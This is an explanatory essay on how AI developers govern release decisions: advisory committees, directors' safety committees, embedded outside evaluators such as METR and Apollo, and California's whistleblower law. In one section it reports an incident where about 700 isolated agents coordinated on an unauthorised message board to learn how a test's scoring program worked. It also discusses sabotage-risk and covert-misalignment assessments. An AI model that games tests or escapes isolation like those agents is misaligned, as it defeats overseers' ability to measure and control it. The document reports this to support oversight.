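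The need for secrecy is another reason to limit how many people have a vote. Anyone with a veto needs to see everything that bears on the decision, including weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, and each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak. OpenAI lets employees request summaries of test results but withholds some highly sensitive material even from them. However, a committee of employees can read secrets without the information leaving the company. Secrecy is therefore a better argument against giving a vote to outsiders than to safety staff.

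### From test results to a release at OpenAI

Under the 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on a model before its release and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical danger level. A High model could significantly worsen existing threats of severe harm, while a Critical one could create a threat with no real precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

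A second report covers the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group sends its recommendation, with reasons, to the company's leadership, which can reject it. Leadership can also decide without the group, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, and chooses whom to reappoint. The group makes the final decision only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

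Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, chaired the group, and that the framework did not name the group's members. A former employee told the outlet that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out what the company had promised and whether it had kept its word.

Leadership also controls the teams that supply the group's evidence. In the framework's beta version, OpenAI gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which reported to the group. According to Obsolete, by April 2025 the company had moved two successive heads of that team to other jobs and spread its work over several teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

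The Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, sits above leadership. It originally included the chief executive, Sam Altman, but by September 2024 he had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, was to chair it. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework, the committee can also review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse leadership's decisions.

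When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions. On safety and security questions, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This partly addresses the worry that executives answer to owners who profit from speed.

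OpenAI's later documents keep the division between advice and decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on deployment. It adds that OpenAI will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations. OpenAI sends material changes to this document to the committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and must publish the changes with its reasons within 30 days.

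OpenAI said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level in cybersecurity, but it had not yet updated the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the framework as being rewritten. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contained no change to the powers of the advisory group or the directors' committee.

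In the same announcement, OpenAI did give some staff more power over work in progress. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue, and OpenAI accepts that some false alarms will interrupt work. Pausing one activity for a few hours is much less disruptive than delaying a release, which may be why OpenAI was willing to delegate the decision.

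In November 2026 OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the directors' committee. That wording is looser than the 2025 framework, which had the group review every deployment in scope. But the newer statement also covers earlier stages of development, which the older rules mostly did not.

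### Anthropic's officer and its trust

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decision at Anthropic under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks from May 2025 until February 2026. The officer oversaw the policy, and their duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. If a release needed both approvals, the officer had a veto. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge other people's. Doing both is awkward, because an officer who has approved a release is badly placed to criticise it.

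Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. They could report the officer's conduct to directors instead. The company also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

Internal teams at Anthropic reviewed the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and in some circumstances their views informed the decision to deploy it. Anthropic had no standing committee whose job was to challenge that decision. But before deployment, the company had to send the decision to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the safeguards report and any internal or external feedback. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They had no vote on a release under the policy, but by the company's 2023 account, they can appoint a growing share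 of its directors, and eventually a majority.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3, which removed its commitment to pause on its own initiative. Stelling and colleagues did not score this version, but they note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. The promise to pause under stated conditions had settled part of the decision in advance, so removing it leaves more to executives' judgement.

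The table places these bodies on the ladder of influence. The Anthropic entries describe version 2.2.

| Body | Highest rung | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | To be heard | Leadership can decide without it |
| OpenAI's alerted teams | To stop one activity | The power does not extend to releases |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | To stop a release | It depends on others for information |
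| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | To stop, if both approvals were necessary | The documents leave the role unclear |
| Anthropic staff who report breaches | To be heard | They could not hold up a decision |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | To be heard | It could act only through the directors it appoints |

None of the purely advisory bodies had a clear right to a written answer. Only directors, and possibly one executive, can stop a release, and they are further from the evidence than the people advising them.

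### What twelve developers put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks with those of ten other developers, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (the company did not mention the practice) to 100% (it met the highest standard). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

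Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance is 20%, but a framework that combined the best governance practices found across the twelve companies would score 75%. Other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so companies can't easily blame that gap on AI being new.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90% for having a committee of directors that oversees risk. None of the other ten companies scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit, in which employees independent of a project check whether the company's controls work. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, although it was unclear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

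Outside review was more common but often narrow. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising annual external audits. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, which covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it provided for outside checks on security and safeguards but not on whether it followed its own framework. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

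The study supports the advisory model in one respect. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the highest mark on that criterion, but only 50% for having someone able to challenge management, partly because leadership can make decisions without the committee.

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft disclosed less about their governance. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils that reviewed decisions, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Meta scored 15%. It mentioned a leadership team for these decisions and consultation with outside experts where relevant, but no standing body to challenge management. Microsoft scored 25%. It made named senior executives responsible for risks and offered staff anonymous reporting with protection from retaliation. All three leave the decision with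 executives, and their disclosures don't support placing their advisers above the second rung.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and companies may have good practices that they haven't documented. Developers can also break written promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results that its framework had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which has the second-highest governance score.

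Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy and, in December 2025, published a separate compliance framework. OpenAI added its governance framework in 2026 and then announced the rewrite of the older one. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and the researchers found that some commitments in both had become weaker.

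### Designing a safety board

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Ethics boards cover more than safety, but designing a safety board involves the same choices. OpenAI's advisory group is inside the company, its advice is not binding, and the people it advises appoint its members.

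A board can be a separate organisation with a contract that sets out its powers. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions, though these concern content on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models. An outside board is harder for managers to pressure but may be easier for them to leave out of decisions. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which publicly withdrew their support but also left the company without most of its critics.

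Objections to a board's members can end it before it does any work. Google closed an external AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members it had chosen.

Schuett and colleagues think an advisory board would reduce risk more if it could communicate directly with the directors, preferably with a risk committee. They also warn that an additional board can make other teams less careful, because those teams may assume the board will catch whatever they miss. This problem would be worst if the board only had time for a superficial check.

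The power to appoint and remove members of a safety advisory board may be as important as the power to block a release. An adviser who depends on the chief executive for reappointment has a reason to soften her objections. If only the company's directors could appoint and remove members, the chief executive could still overrule the advisory board but couldn't change who sat on it. Supporters of executive control would give up very little, because the chief executive would still make the decisions.

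### When nobody sees the adviser overruled

The main objection to the advisory model is that executives can ignore a warning without anyone finding out. In the invented case of the two-week release, suppose the engineer persuades the safety board to recommend a delay, but the vice-president releases the model anyway. He looks decisive if the release goes well, and if it goes badly, he can say the evidence was mixed and the directors may never learn that his advisers told him to wait.

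Supporters of the advisory model can reasonably reply that an executive who rejects advice should have to write down why, and that the directors should receive both the advice and his reasons. He can still overrule his advisers, but he risks his reputation and perhaps his job each time, so he will tend to do it only when he is confident.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasons for deploying major releases, although it may redact them. But the decision-making rules don't require leadership to explain why it rejected a recommendation, or to tell the directors' committee that it did. The committee can demand a report, but if nobody tells it about the rejection, it may not know to ask for one.

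Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came closer, because the Trust received both the decision and internal feedback before deployment. A written objection could therefore reach people outside management in time. However, Anthropic could decide how much feedback to seek, and the Trust could not delay the release while it read the objection.

Written reasons also have drawbacks. A plaintiff's lawyer may read them, so executives may settle difficult questions in conversation and leave a bland record. If every objection goes to the directors, advisers may object only in the worst cases, and directors who receive too many objections will stop reading them. A company could limit these effects by notifying directors only when an executive overrules a formal recommendation, which should be rare if executives take the advice seriously.

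The argument for a single accountable decision-maker depends on a rule like this. Directors cannot hold an executive responsible for overruling a warning they never heard about, and they cannot reverse the decision in time if they hear about it only after the release. Anyone who defends executive control on grounds of accountability therefore has reason to give safety staff a written answer, the third rung of the ladder, and to let them take a rejected warning to the directors before release.

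## The argument that outside evaluators should see everything and publish, but not decide

Directors cannot act on warnings that never reach them, and the public cannot act on most of what AI companies know about their models for the same reason. One proposed remedy is to let outside evaluators see a company's internal evidence and publish their conclusions, while executives still make the decisions. These evaluators would be on the fourth rung of the ladder of influence, with no power to delay or stop anything.

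In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His first step was for companies to bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, he said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on the day the essay appeared that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company. Days later, OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

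On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of directors. OpenAI describes its own promise as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could meet that description while giving evaluators much less access than Altman had pledged.

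### Why publish and not decide

Most frontier research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is moving and how quickly the risks are growing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, made this point in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Full disclosure could help attackers and competitors, so a trusted evaluator would read the evidence and tell everyone else what it implies.

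Any pressure on the company would then come from people who read the evaluator's reports. An investor might pay less for its shares, a large custommight delay a purchase, or a legislator might call a hearing. Executives who expect such reactions have a reason to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes. In the invented case of the two-week release, an evaluator could tell the vice-president that next month's report will describe the gap in the monitoring tool. He could still release on time, but he would have to defend that choice in public.

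One reason not to give evaluators a veto as well is that those who approved a release would be tempted to defend their approval when they next reviewed the same model. The earlier objections to vetoes also apply. Managers may be guarded with someone who can halt their project, and being able to measure a risk well doesn't determine how much of it to accept.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Bank inspectors generally keep their findings confidential, but they work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but cannot order anything. So if bank inspection works, that is only weak evidence that publication alone would work.

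### From testing models to reviewing companies

METR started as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI, but its testers wrote that they could not reliably judge the model's risks without examining the final version and fine-tuning it (training it further) themselves. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had piloted "informal" procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and thought that evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. It had no power to oversee these companies, so its silence about a model was no assurance that the model was safe.

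For several years METR mostly published tests of models. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 was published with some material redacted, including details of a checklist of assurances and some long extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions didn't affect the report's conclusions or tone. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the report because METR had not intended it as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

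METR then began to review the companies' own arguments as well. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, assessed the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". To check this, METR (2025) read unredacted internal material, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. For a similar report in March 2026, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This gave readers an opinion on the redactions from a reviewer who had seen the redacted text.

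METR was more critical in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

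METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR published a second version of its review to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The corrections addressed the miscounted answer, but METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported. By then, Opus 4.6 had been on the market for about three months. The review improved the public record and may have improved Anthropic's next survey, but it came too late to affect the release.

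### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was quicker and much more constrained. METR's *Updates* records that in late July 2026 METR published an outline of the questions outsiders should answer after such an incident and the access they might need. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

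METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how a test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

Three people could not read all this in six days, because each would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages and files a day. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' analyses often omitted key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

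The report gave outsiders a detailed account of the attack that did not come only from OpenAI. But it also showed that full access is of little use to evaluators who lack the time and staff to read everything. A company can limit an evaluator by keeping the visit short, even if it withholds no documents.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in a report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would have made it harder to compare the companies.

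Leaks are a reasonable concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

One of Reuters' sources said that by October 8 Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

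METR's own proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published on October 14, divides the work into three parts. The first covers incidents inside the company and whether training could be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second covers whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR wants to interview staff in private, publish promptly and disclose any limits the company placed on the evaluation. It also thinks evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

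Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it is setting up three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
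- **Third tier:** they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its agreement, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises the terms of Apollo's.

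| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
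| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | OpenAI chooses the employees, and Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Response to redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions | Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

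OpenAI's other two agreements are narrower or vaguer. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. It had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover monitoring. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work.

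The rules about talking to employees may matter most in practice. Suppose the engineer in the invented case wants to tell an evaluator about the gap in her monitoring tool. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, she could raise it over lunch, and METR could look for evidence in the company's systems and publish what it found. At OpenAI, if she were not on the approved list, Apollo would have to inform the company before having a substantive conversation with her, so her managers might learn that she had come forward.

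Even if the engineer was on the list, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what she said. OpenAI can defend this rule as a protection against rumour and honest misunderstanding. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not learn what she had said.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because outsiders can test released models but have no other way to learn about internal ones.

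However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the directors who can halt a release. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to them. Because the committee otherwise relies on management, this arrangement could influence a decision more than a public report would. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

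METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger than any of the terms at OpenAI, but they cover only one evaluator. Apollo can publish its conclusions without OpenAI's approval, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies chose their evaluators, which raises the separate question of how independent those evaluators are.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI has not yet given outside evaluators full access. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who spoke to NPR for WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee can talk to colleagues without first checking a list, and can come across a problem that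 nobody thought to include in a project's scope. Von Arx said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

The evaluations also cover a limited range of subjects. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things.

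OpenAI has done better on its promise of editorial independence. Apollo and Transluce will write their own conclusions, and both can say that a restriction affected them. However, an evaluator that is free to write its own conclusions may still be unable to show the evidence for them.

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

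Starting with a pilot is reasonable, particularly when a company is letting outsiders handle secrets, but Altman did not pledge a pilot. Anthropic had announced employee-like access for METR a month earlier, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less.

### How fast AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026 is the best example so far of what deep access can reveal. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic provided data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR interviewed the company's researchers.

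METR published its answer on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate rests partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody without inside access could have made the correction.

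METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI contributes about 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old rate, AI contributes only about 0.24 times the old rate.

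Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if half the time on a job is spent waiting for experiments to finish and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.85 times faster.

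The main estimate could also be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it lacked confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Its staff disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

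On the same day, METR published a second review, of what Anthropic had said about this subject in its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public version, the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

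The two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's August report covered the speed of research work up to mid-July, while METR's estimate of a doubling was about the models' abilities in October. But METR's criticism was about acceleration that was already happening, so the later date of its estimate does not answer that criticism. Someone who read only the public report could not have detected the understatement.

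Readers could not check METR's work properly either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that the report did not achieve transparency about evidence and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

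McCandlish defended the redactions while accepting that they made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that an explanation of what was driving the speed-up would be "commercially sensitive" and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good argument for keeping technical methods secret, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether it justified every redaction, because the same material was commercially valuable to Anthropic. METR said much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have read it differently, and one evaluator's summary cannot replace their judgement.

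The redactions do not show that Anthropic broke its October terms. McCandlish said this project began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, but one of them is model architecture, which may include information that matters for safety. Outsiders will not know how narrow the categories are until a redaction is disputed.

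### What publication changed

Outside evaluators have most clearly affected what companies say. METR's criticism in May led to corrections in a risk report. Its November assessment gave the public an estimate that included unreleased models, and Anthropic responded by promising to publish its own analysis of its speed, along with new steps on safety and security. OpenAI later released data on how well successive models predict text, which thezvi saw as a good sign, although it isn't clear that outside evaluators influenced the release.

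Access has improved too. METR went from informal tests to having office space and company laptops at Anthropic. It is hard to say how much earlier publications contributed, because the Hugging Face attack and the political reaction to it were also pushing companies to give evaluators more access. Anthropic softened its position on editorial control before Reuters reported on the dispute, so the report did not cause the change. Amodei's public promise probably helped, since evaluators could quote it in the negotiations.

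The effect on decisions is much harder to find. Anthropic left Opus 4.6 on the market after the May review, and METR's view of the risk gave it no reason to withdraw the model. By the time METR published its November assessment, Anthropic had finished training the three unreleased models behind the acceleration, the last of them in September or October. McCandlish's response did not include a slowdown.

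None of these cases properly tests whether publicity can stop a dangerous release, because METR had not said that a particular release was too dangerous to go ahead. The November findings came closest to challenging a company's conduct. They also exposed a weakness in relying on publicity, which works best on executives who would be embarrassed by a finding. Amodei had already said that AI was advancing too fast, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But if Anthropic slowed down alone, its competitors could carry on, so its executives could accept METR's findings and still continue.

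A company may find it harder to ignore a report that it has crossed a threshold it set itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the November report with the policy and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said that Anthropic would explain in the coming weeks where it stood in relation to the policy. METR can publicly dispute that explanation but cannot make Anthropic act as if it had crossed the threshold.

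## The argument that these rights must come from law

Most of the influence that safety staff and evaluators now have, including METR's powers at Anthropic, rests on terms that the developer wrote and could change. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause, and most American companies that set up works councils in the 1920s later abandoned them. People who want these rights in law argue that an engineer can't rely on a protection her employer can cancel, because the employer has most reason to cancel it when her warning would be expensive to act on.

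### The letter of June 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Publicity led the company to change its policy, but nothing prevented it from adopting a similar one later.

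Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on June 4, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of those signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They said companies had only weak duties to tell governments what they knew about their systems' dangers, and no duty to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, they argued, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company. They added that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

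The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the directors, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

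These principles cover the first, second and fourth rungs of the ladder of influence. None requires a company to answer a warning or to delay or stop a release. Saunders, one of the signatories, added in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that people should be able to get concerns addressed without having to trust the company to handle them on its own.

The letter asks companies for voluntary promises, even though it says that not all of them can be relied on to share information voluntarily. This reasoning supports legislation better than it supports voluntary promises. California passed a law on the subject the following year.

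### What happens when an engineer uses California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk.

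The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. It protects other employees only when they report a violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, found it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

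Covered employees must also be reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and that an attack directed by a human falls outside the definition however large it is.

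The hypothetical engineer would probably struggle to show that the gap in her monitoring tool threatens more than 50 people. She may have an easier route if the company has promised in its published framework to monitor the model whenever it works as an agent. Releasing the model with the gap could then breach the framework, which would violate state law, and any employee who reports such a violation is protected.

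A whistleblower can take her report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The law does not expressly protect her if she goes to a journalist. A large developer must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update her every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director she accuses.

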